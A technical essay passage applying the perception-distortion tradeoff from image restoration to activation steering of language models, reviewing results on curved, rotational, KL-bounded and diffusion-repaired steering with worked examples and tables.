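1. The squared error of any method equals D* plus the average squared distance between its output X̂ and X*. The cross-term vanishes because the method has no information about X beyond Y.
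2. This average squared distance is at least the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of X̂ and X*, because that distance uses the cheapest possible pairing.
3. By the triangle inequality, if X̂ is within P of the originals, and X* is at distance P* from them, then X̂ is at least P* − P from X*.

Together these show that no method can beat the formula. Freirich and colleagues then give a method that achieves it. Take X* and the most accurate of the perfectly realistic estimates, X̂₀, and average them:

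X̂_P = (1 − P/P*) X̂₀ + (P/P*) X*

Perfect realism therefore adds (P*)² to the minimum error, D*. This addition is never more than D*, because (P*)² is the smallest average squared distance over all possible pairings, and pairing each original with its own X* gives D*. So perfect realism at most doubles the minimum error.

The extra distortion grows with the square of the progress made towards perfect realism, so the first steps add little. Closing half the gap adds only a quarter of the distortion that closing all of it would. Weak steering does little harm in the toy model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues for the same reason.

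### A worked example

Suppose X and the noise N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N. Then Y has variance 2.

The best estimate is X* = Y/2. Its error is 0.5, but its standard deviation is only 0.707, so its outputs bunch too closely around zero. For normal distributions with equal means, the Wasserstein-2 distance is simply the difference between the standard deviations, so P* = 0.293. Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead of ½ restores the standard deviation to 1. The error becomes

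E[(X − Y/√2)²] = 1 + 1 − 2/√2 = 0.586

which agrees with the formula, 0.5 + 0.293².

Many restoration programs instead draw a random sample from the posterior, the distribution of possible originals given Y. Here, they add fresh noise of variance ½ to Y/2. The outputs have exactly the same distribution as the originals, but the mean squared error is 1.0, because the original and the sample each scatter around Y/2 with variance ½.

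| Method | Output when Y = 2 | Standard deviation of outputs | Distance from originals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, Y/2 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Equal blend of Y/2 and Y/√2 | 1.21 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.521 |
| Most accurate realistic estimate, Y/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Posterior sample | 1 plus noise | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random original, ignoring Y | random | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

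Perfect realism therefore raises the error by at least 17 per cent, while posterior sampling raises it by 100 per cent. Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling often adds unnecessary error. They show that, under some assumptions about the data, it is optimal when Y reveals some components of X perfectly and gives no information about the rest.

### Later versions of the theorem

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so a result for discrete outputs fits them more closely. Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024), in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, proved that when X and Y can take only finitely many values, D(P) consists of straight segments, for any measure of error and a broad family of measures of realism. Error can then rise at a substantial rate from the first small gain in realism. Suppose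 a smudge hides a letter that is "a" 80 per cent of the time and "b" 20 per cent. Always guessing "a" is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but "b" never appears. Guessing "b" at random a fifth of the time produces the right mixture of letters but raises the error rate to 32 per cent. Between these two methods, each percentage point cut from total variation adds 0.6 points of error.

Some extensions cover compression, where the number of bits becomes a third quantity in the tradeoff. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) derives a curve with the same kind of threshold as the formula above. When the realism requirement is loose enough, the most accurate code already meets it, so the penalty is zero. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) points out that work in this area assumes,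 rather than derives from first principles, that a divergence between distributions measures how real a picture looks.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard of realism. For each damaged picture, the outputs must have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced it. The estimate Y/√2 fails this test because when Y = 2 it always returns 1.41, whereas the possible originals are spread around 1. Only posterior sampling passes, so the extra squared error required for perfect realism in the worked example rises from 0.086 to 0.5. The photographs and the damage are the same in both analyses, so the increase comes from changing the population that the outputs must match. The paper itself studies uncertainty instead of squared error, and measures it by the entropy power of the error, which for a normal distribution is the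 variance. It shows that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

### Putting steering in place of restoration

Here the argument becomes an analogy, because none of these theorems concerns language models. The closest correspondence is probably this:

| Image restoration | Activation steering |
|---|---|
| Damaged copy Y | The model's activation h before steering |
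| Estimate X̂ | The steered activation h̃ |
| Distortion | How far the result falls short of the requested edit |
| Perceptual quality | Divergence between steered and natural activations |
| Original X | No obvious counterpart |

The bare theorem survives the missing original. Let L(h, h̃) measure the shortfall in the edit, and let q be the population of natural activations that we want to match. Define

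N(s) = min d(q, p_h̃) subject to E[L(h, h̃)] ≤ s

with the minimum over all steering methods. The two steps of Blau and Michaeli's proof still work. Tolerating a larger shortfall admits more methods, and tossing a coin between two methods mixes both their average shortfalls and their output populations. So N(s) is non-increasing, and convex if d is.

This proves very little, since N(s) could still be zero everywhere. In restoration, the loss of information rules that out. Nothing comparable is hidden in steering, because the method can read h exactly and the user has specified the edit.

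We could construct an original for steering. For each prompt, let X be the activation the model would have formed if the prompt had also asked for the behaviour, let Y be the activation without that request, and treat steering as an attempt to estimate X from Y. The formula of Freirich and colleagues then applies exactly, and D* measures how badly Y predicts X. If two prompts lead to nearly the same Y but very different cheerful states, the most accurate steered state lies between those two states and may resemble neither, as with the blurred digits.

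But earlier tokens may contain the missing information, and a method that read them could make a better estimate. In principle the model could run on the longer prompt, which would leave no error. Most users would also accept any suitable cheerful answer, not just the one that a particular prompt would have produced. The repair method of Luo and colleagues is closer to true restoration, because it deliberately destroys information by adding noise to a steered state before cleaning the state up.

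Coin-tossing is also harder to justify in steering. If a developer wants every answer to be polite, steering a random half of the answers would meet the average target for a half-strength edit, but the other half would be no more polite than before.

### Which natural population?

In image restoration, the obvious reference population is the original photographs. Steering has at least two candidates, all ordinary text and text that shows the concept, and the tradeoff is unavoidable under one but avoidable under the other.

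Suppose 10 per cent of what a model ordinarily writes is cheerful, and a user wants everything to be cheerful. The total variation distance between the steered output and the model's ordinary text must then be at least 0.9, whatever the steering method. An ideal observer who saw one output could tell whether it was steered or ordinary with at least 95 per cent accuracy. This distance is unavoidable, but it doesn't require any answer to be worse, because a method that picked only from the model's naturally cheerful answers would have the same distance of 0.9.

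Now suppose that cheerful text is the reference and that each activation is a single number. Activations are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for neutral texts and mean 3 for cheerful ones. Adding 3 to every neutral activation gives exactly the cheerful distribution. This shift applies the whole edit and the resulting activations match the reference, so N(s) is zero everywhere.

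*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes the general point with optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. If two groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance, meaning both have the same spread in any given direction, the optimal map just adds the difference in means. If the covariances differ, the map must also stretch or squeeze. In the example, suppose the cheerful activations have a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding 3 leaves the steered group twice as wide as it should be, at a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.5 from the cheerful group. The map h̃ = 3 + 0.5h removes the mismatch.

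Spreads do differ in practice. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports that activations in current generative models mostly have a single peak, but that their standard deviations vary between behaviours. Methods that only shift the mean can therefore overshoot or undershoot. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives a steering map that matches both means and covariances while changing the original activations as little as possible in squared distance. Among steering methods, this map is the closest analogue of Y/√2, the most accurate restoration that is perfectly realistic. Matching means and covariances guarantees that the whole distributions match only if the activations are normally distributed, and Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones with the same means and covariances.

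Even when the reference is natural cheerful text, matching it can conflict with staying on the subject, which users also want. Suppose half the prompts are about weddings and half about funerals, while 95 per cent of natural cheerful text on these subjects is about weddings. If the steered model stays on the subject, its outputs are split evenly, and their total variation distance from natural cheerful text is 0.45. To match that text perfectly, the model would have to answer 45 per cent of all prompts with text about weddings when the user had asked about funerals. Here N(s) falls by one point for each point that s rises. There is some natural cheerful writing about funerals, so the sensible response is to change the reference and compare cheerful answers about funerals with that writing.

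### Asking for more than natural text contains

Changing the reference can't help if the user asks for something that no natural text shows. Return to cheerful activations with mean 3, and suppose the user wants a mean of 5. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. Any method that fully satisfies this request therefore leaves the steered activations at least 2 units from the natural cheerful ones. If the user will tolerate a shortfall of s, the smallest possible distance is

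N(s) = (2 − s)₊

This has a threshold, like the formula of Freirich and colleagues. Stronger steering brings the activations closer to natural cheerful text until their mean reaches 3, and moves them away beyond that. With natural cheerful text as the reference, the limit therefore depends on how much of the concept natural text contains. For a difference-of-means vector, α = 1 reaches the natural average exactly.

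Image generators behave roughly this way. *HyperTransport* (2026) describes a method for steering them with a strength from 0 (no intervention) to 1 (full transport to the distribution of pictures with the concept). As strength increased to 1, the concept became steadily clearer and fidelity to the input gradually fell. Above 1, the concept score kept rising while fidelity dropped, and the average of the two scores was highest at exactly 1. This evidence is suggestive at best, because fidelity to the input is not the same as naturalness.

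To prove that the loss in steering is unavoidable, a theorem would therefore need a reference population that stays fixed while the user asks for more of the behaviour. Both the score for the edit and the divergence would have to behave properly when methods are mixed. An average score does, but a harmonic mean of average scores may not. Above all, the theorem would have to show that no method can both satisfy the request and match the population, either because the method lacks some information or because natural activations with the requested properties are too rare. To cover fluency, it would also have to connect the divergence to the quality of individual texts. The three-day shift round the weekday ring shows why this is hard, since it matched the population but made every answer wrong.

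### The nearest proved results

No one appears to have published a version of the perception-distortion theorem for steering. The closest results apply only to small changes to an activation, and they measure how much steering changes the model's predictions rather than how far it moves activations from the distribution of natural activations.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, start from the fact that a small change δ in an activation changes the model's next-token distribution by a KL divergence of approximately

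½ δᵀGδ

The matrix G combines how the later layers pass the change on with how sensitive the token probabilities are to the last activation. Let q now be the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, and require the score to rise by ρ, so that qᵀδ = ρ. Wang and colleagues proved that the cheapest change is

δ* = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q)

where G† is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when G has none. Substituting this back gives a minimum cost of ρ²/(2qᵀG†q), so doubling the change in the concept quadruples the least possible KL divergence. The damage that Nguyen and colleagues minimise is quadratic too, but it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

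Wang and colleagues' formula covers every small change at the chosen point, so it is a lower bound across methods. But it counts the wanted change as part of the damage. To address this, they prove that under a condition they call separability, the same δ* also disturbs the relative probabilities of unrelated words least. For verb endings, separability holds exactly if the odds between "run" and "runs" before steering are the same as those between "walk" and "walks", and so on for every pair.

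They tested this by changing verb endings in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, comparing methods when each changed the concept by the same amount. Difference-of-means steering disturbed unrelated words more than their method did, by median factors of 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8, but difference-of-means did better in about three cases out of ten. The theorem allows this because the quadratic formula is only approximate for changes of useful size, and on the two larger models they also had to approximate the calculation.

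Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, approach the problem from the other side. They fix a budget for the KL divergence on general-purpose prompts and look for the greatest benefit. Their method multiplies the output of each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its own factor. If g records how much each factor helps the target behaviour and F how much it disturbs ordinary predictions, the greatest benefit for a budget ε is, to a first approximation,

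√(2ε gᵀF⁻¹g)

A developer must accept four times the divergence to double the benefit. As before, this quadratic law holds only near the unsteered model.

How much the tradeoff matters depends on the behaviour. A model can refuse harmful requests without writing anything different about recipes or genetics, so steering it towards refusal need not cause a large divergence on general-purpose prompts. When Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B towards refusal, the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test fell from 15.5 to 1.75 per cent, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 1.11 points. When they steered the same model away from toxic language, the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply fell from 19.17 to 1 per cent, with no loss in the average score.

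## The view that the loss comes from steering in straight lines

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the loss to steering in a straight line. No published theorem rules out steering without loss, and the proof that very strong steering erases the prompt applies only when activations move along a straight line.

The ring of weekdays shows how far a straight path can stray from natural states. If the seven days are spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from the nearest days (Tuesday and Wednesday) and 1.22 from the farthest (Saturday), so it doesn't clearly represent any day. The path round the ring passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and is 38 per cent longer.

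### Fitting curves to activations and outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of question, about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages. One asks how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32, and built a curve in three steps:

1. They compressed each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64, keeping the directions in which the activations varied most.
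2. They averaged all the activations with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and an open one for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, which makes the ordinary distance between two lists a standard measure of how much the distributions differ. The weekday outputs also formed a ring, because when the model answers Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

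The two curves matched closely. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

### Two paths between the same endpoints

Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for the first and last answers. As t goes from 0 to 1, linear steering moves the activation through

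h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

and manifold steering moves it through

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two answers on the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, replaced the compressed part of a question's activation with each point, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions.

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curved path, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

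To put a number on this, they defined the "energy" of a path as the average, along its length, of

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where p is the steered output and q is the closest point on the curve of natural outputs. The distance is zero when the two are identical. An even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from a certain Monday.

| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
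| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. The ratios are easier to interpret than the energy values, because an energy of 5.21 for ages, taken literally, would mean that steered outputs had almost nothing in common with natural ones even on the curved path.

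Both paths end at the Thursday average, however, so the curved path around the ring has no advantage for steering all the way to Thursday. The experiment shows that the curved path is better at strengths between 0 and 1, but text usually becomes incoherent when steering is strong.

### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce each output on it. The search did not use the activation curve, but it found bent paths that resembled it. Measured by R², where 1 is a perfect match, the recovered paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

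The agreement between the two procedures is better evidence than the energy figures that the curve is related to how the model computes its answers, because the procedures could have disagreed. The lower score for ages suggests that activations some distance from the curve can also produce natural outputs, as one would expect from the harmless departures that Grant and colleagues describe.

The approach also worked on a layout the model could not have learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of the nouns visited on a long random walk. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted vertical position and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the opposite. In a small video model of a car climbing a hill, steering in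 a straight line between two positions produced a blurred car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill.

### How much the curve matters

Steering off the curve can do damage that is less obvious than a jump between weekdays. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. They then tried to steer the mean of the predictions from 300 to 500, halfway between 300 and 700, while keeping the standard deviation at 100.

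Linear steering moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A halfway state could produce too much spread if it acted like an even mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700, which has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224.

The wide predictions were wrong but not necessarily unnatural. When the list itself switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the unsteered model also widened its predictions, and it narrowed them again only after about 300 more numbers. A straight path may therefore lead to a state that would be natural in another situation, such as when the model's predictions are uncertain.

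Steering hardly needs to follow a curve for some concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B's activations for outdoor temperatures as a line and those for colours as a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports that some concepts are more linear than others.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured curvature by dividing the length of the shortest path between two points along an estimated surface by the straight-line distance between them. The ratio is 1 if the surface is flat. It was often well above 1 for activations concerning power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and it differed among these concepts. The estimate also lengthens paths through regions with little data, so the ratio does not measure curvature alone.

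In a more controlled test, they placed artificial activations on patches of spheres and varied the radius. When the spheres were large and the patches nearly flat, straight and curved steering did about equally well. When the spheres were small, straight steering pushed the activations far off the surface, while curved steering pushed them only about a third as far.

### Turning an activation without lengthening it

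Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If later layers are adapted to activations of a certain length, it might be better to change only the direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this by rotating each activation in a plane that contains the steering vector. When length is fixed, adding a vector is equivalent to rotating the activation by less than 180 degrees, and removing a concept is equivalent to rotating it until it is perpendicular to the vector.

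Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether keeping the length fixed helps. Let x be an activation of length r, and let s be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Subtract from x its component along s, and let v be the direction of what remains, again with length 1. Rotating x until the cosine of its angle with s equals γ gives

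y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Addition can reach the same angle by increasing the component along s without changing the component along v. Suppose x has length 10 and is at right angles to s, and the target is γ = 0.7. Rotation produces 7 units along s and leaves 7.1 of the original 10 along v, a loss of 29 per cent. Addition produces 9.8 units along s and keeps all 10 along v, but increases the length to 14.

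Aparin and Gaintseva compared such methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers detected the concepts about as well from an activation's direction as from the whole activation, but hardly better than chance from its length. This supports the main idea behind rotation. At high values of γ, however, strict rotation raised perplexity on ordinary text far more than adding a vector to reach the same angle, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy more. Making the rotated activations 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7, while measures of the wanted behaviour varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested.

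They suggest that a longer activation can carry more information besides the steered concept. Another possible explanation, based on the architecture, is that extra length limits how far later layers turn the activation when they respond badly to its new direction. Because of the rescaling, the next layer computes the same update whether the activation has length 10 or 14, and that update turns a short activation further than a long one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that preserving one natural property exactly can make the text worse.

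### A second test on the same questions

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) reused the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues, with the instruction-tuned version of the same model and about 21 paraphrases of each question. They tested the straight line, the fitted curve and a path of their own. To find their path, they trained a small neural network to map activations so that distances on the map matched the differences between the model's outputs, and then followed the shortest paths on this map. The method requires a list of possible answers, but not their order or the right answer to each question.

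| Task (number of answers) | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, learned path | Final probability of target, straight line or fitted curve | Final probability of target, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

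The fitted curve lost nearly all its advantage over the straight line, which raises doubts about how well it carries over to new wordings and to a differently trained version of the model. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because neither path steered the model properly. At the end of the weekday paths, the target was the most likely token for only 29 per cent of the pairs, and steering that barely changes the output can score well on naturalness for that reason alone.

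The learned path gave more natural outputs and stronger steering for weekdays and months, so naturalness and steering strength don't always conflict. For ages, it steered far more strongly than the other paths, but its outputs were by far the least natural.

The learned method's successes may have little to do with the shape of its path. It replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the other two methods replaced only the compressed part. When Oozeer and colleagues trained similar networks on the compressed activations, for weekdays and for some settings with months, the resulting paths steered no better than the straight line. Replacing the whole activation also discards whatever it contained about the prompt. That does little harm when the model has only one word left to write, but it could ruin a longer answer.

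### Open-ended text and traits without a known order

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only next-token predictions and have not yet tested refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or persuasion. They knew the order of the weekdays and the ages in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of the states of sycophancy to draw a curve through.

Raval and colleagues' method in effect expands an activation's list of coordinates to include their products, up to the second or third power. It computes a difference of means in this larger space, takes a straight step there, and approximately converts the result back into an ordinary activation. The straight step becomes a curved one in the original space, and its size and direction depend on where the activation started.

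On multiple-choice questions, this method produced a larger change than linear steering in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for linear steering. The exception was corrigibility in the same model, where it produced a change of 17 points, against 21 for linear steering.

Open-ended writing gave less consistent results. A judge model rated each trait from 0 to 100, and these are the average increases:

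| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Straight-line steering did better than curved steering on three of the four traits in Llama and one in Phi. Raval and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers vary in many ways besides the trait, which may change the shape of the surface. The ratings measure only the strength of the trait, so they can't show whether curved steering produces more readable text at the same strength.

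Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, provide better evidence on readable text. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and asked each character 40 questions. Each character's vector is the model's average activation with that character minus its average without one. To move from one character to another, they linked every character to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through this network and smoothed it. They then steered the models with vectors from ten points along the route and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each.

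The curved route helped more when it departed further from a straight line. For the quarter of character pairs with the largest departures, the coherence score in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.72 on the curved route, 0.60 with a simple rotation between the two characters, and 0.58 on the straight route. For the quarter with the smallest departures, all methods did about equally well. Xu, Xu and Wu recommend the curved route when it is more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line, which was true of about 60 per cent of random pairs.

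The coherence score measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, so a model that kept repeating itself would score well. The human ratings are more convincing. Three people rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.82 for curved steering and 3.41 for linear steering. The gain is modest, but it was measured on whole conversations rather than single tokens.

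Results for sycophancy are weaker. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested rotation as a baseline and reports an average improvement of 2.2 percentage points. The method turned every activation to the same angle in the rotation plane, whatever the user had written. That may be enough for a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, but how much a model should agree depends on whether the user is right.

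### Beyond the last natural state

Wurgaft and colleagues, like Xu, Xu and Wu, steered between states that the models already form. If a user wants more of a trait than any natural text shows, the target state lies past the end of the curve, where there are no natural activations to fit it to. The lower bound in the earlier cheerfulness example does not depend on the path, so it also holds for curved steering.

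For ages, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a type of spline with no curvature at its ends, which is usually extended as a straight line. Past the highest age in the data, manifold steering would therefore become linear steering again. A closed loop, such as the days of the week, has a different problem. Steering three days past Thursday leads to Sunday instead of a more extreme form of Thursday.

Following the geometry can fail even within the range of the data. In a second method, Sarfati and colleagues trained detectors for means from 300 to 700 and combined them into a steering direction that changed along the way. This method kept the spread of the predictions roughly right only up to a mean of about 500.

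Better knowledge of natural states would help up to a point. Luo and colleagues' generative repair of steered activations doesn't require knowing the order of the states, but it too is trained only on activations the model has formed. A developer could also extend a curve by finding prompts that bring out more of the trait and adding their activations to the fit, but could then use those prompts instead of steering.

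## Repairing steered states by adding noise and removing it

Curved methods such as that of Wurgaft and colleagues are designed to keep an activation among natural states throughout steering. Luo and colleagues instead add an ordinary steering vector in a straight line, allow the activation to leave those states, and then correct it with a generative model that has learned what natural activations look like. They adapted the idea from image editing.

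### From rough paintings to photographs

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data. In training, developers mix random amounts of noise into real pictures, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove a little of it at a time, applying the network again at every step. Removing it all in one step would not work, because many originals could have produced the same noisy picture and the network's best estimate is their average. That average may be as blurred as the digits that Blau and Michaeli used to illustrate the perception-distortion theorem. After each small step, fewer originals remain plausible, so the average becomes sharper as the noise disappears.

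*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) starts this process partway through. A user paints a bedroom in a few coloured strokes. The program adds noise up to a level t₀, enough to hide the brush marks but not the layout of the room, and denoises from there. At t₀ = 0 the user gets the painting back, and at t₀ = 1 they get a random realistic bedroom.

They also gave a bound on how far the result x̂ can move from the painting x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

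‖x − x̂‖² ≤ σ²(Cσ² + q), where q = d + 2√(−d log δ) − 2 log δ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and d is the number of values in the picture. C is an upper limit on the squared length of the score, the network's estimate of the direction in which pictures become more probable. The published proof has two gaps. It measures the distance from the painting after the noise has gone in, and it drops a cross term when squaring a sum. Closing both gaps gives

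‖x − x̂‖ ≤ √C σ² + σ√(2q)

This is looser, but it still shrinks to zero as the noise does. Adding and removing a small amount of noise therefore cannot turn the painting into a realistic picture if the nearest one is far away.

Meng and colleagues measured the balance on pictures of churches. As t₀ rose, the results looked more like photographs and less like the paintings. They recommend a t₀ between 0.3 and 0.6, with more noise for cruder paintings. Cruder paintings also gave less realistic results. On a measure where lower is more realistic, results from paintings with three colours scored 0.0233, compared with 0.0126 for paintings with 50.

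The method nevertheless beat the older methods on both closeness to the painting and realism. On the churches, its squared distance from the painting was 37.7 and its realism score was 0.016, against 68.5 and 0.035 for the most realistic older method (lower is better for both). An improved method can therefore still trade closeness for realism as its settings change, but match the painting more closely than other methods at any given level of realism.

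### A generative model of activations

Luo and colleagues call their version a Generative Latent Prior. They trained it on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. They ran the model on web text and recorded a billion activations, one per token, at layer 15 of 32.
2. They rescaled each of the 4,096 coordinates to have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. For each activation z₀, they drew random noise ε and a random noise level t between 0 and 1, and mixed the two: z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
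4. They trained a network to predict the velocity u = ε − z₀ from z_t and t, by minimising the squared error.

The velocity is the direction in which the mixture moves as t increases, so following it backwards removes noise. The network is a stack of feed-forward blocks without attention and processes one token's activation at a time. It has 3.4 billion parameters, more than 40% as many as the model whose activations it describes. Training used no labels for concepts or behaviours, so the same network can repair activations steered towards any of them.

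The repair itself takes four steps:

1. Add αv to the activation and rescale the coordinates as in training.
2. Mix in fresh noise at a starting noise level of t = 0.5.
3. Go from t = 0.5 down to 0 in 20 steps. A step from t to t′ changes the state to z_t + û(t′ − t), where û is the velocity the network predicts.
4. Undo the rescaling and pass the result to the next layer.

The value of 0.5 adds less noise than a t₀ of 0.5 would in Meng and colleagues' method, for which they recommend 0.3 to 0.6. Their t₀ is a time on a noise schedule, not a share of noise. On the schedule they used for images of bedrooms and churches, the recommended range corresponds to about 0.55 to 0.86 for t in the mixing formula above.

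### How natural the generated states are

Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared populations with the Fréchet distance:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two populations, S₁ and S₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those averages and covariances. In one dimension, it is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

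The baseline for comparison was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder had an advantage because it started from real activations, while the generative model started from pure noise.

| Steered model | Two natural samples | Generated states | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 to 0.68 | 1.99 |
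| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The first column gives the distance between two natural samples, which is not zero because the samples are finite. For the 1B model, the generated states came closer to the natural ones as the generative model grew from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. For the 8B model, the generated samples are more than twice as far from natural states, by the Fréchet distance, as a second natural sample would be. Luo and colleagues describe their samples as "near-indistinguishable" from real activations, which is fair for their plot of the two directions in which activations vary most, but not by this distance. Even a perfect match would not prove the samples indistinguishable from real activations, as the synthetic activations of Finlayson and colleagues showed.

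In a second test, closer to actual use, Luo and colleagues applied the repair to unsteered activations at t = 0.5 and let the language model continue from the result. The model's cross-entropy rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they used the sparse autoencoder. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, whose activations were not used to train the generative model, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. The repair does less harm than the autoencoder, but it does some harm even to activations that were never steered.

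### Steering with repair

The repair improved the tradeoff curve in three kinds of experiment. In the first, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B along 500 directions from the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each direction had a written description of the texts that activate it, and a judge model scored the output for fluency and for how well it matched the description. In the second, they steered the instruction-tuned version towards being evil, being sycophantic and inventing facts. In the third, they used difference-of-means vectors to steer continuations of neutral opening phrases towards a positive or negative tone, which they measured with a separate sentiment classifier.

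At a given fluency, the repaired text generally showed more of the concept. But in every case, with or without repair, the text that expressed the concept most strongly was less fluent.

Repair allowed stronger steering at the same fluency. Asked to continue "as a young child" in a positive tone, Llama 8B with an unrepaired vector 1.2 times as long as the average activation repeated that it had been a very good student. With repair, the vector could be 1.6 times as long, and the model wrote about being fascinated by the story of a girl born with a disability. For the evil persona, answers at strength 3 with repair were clearly more menacing than answers at strength 2 without it, but both sets scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

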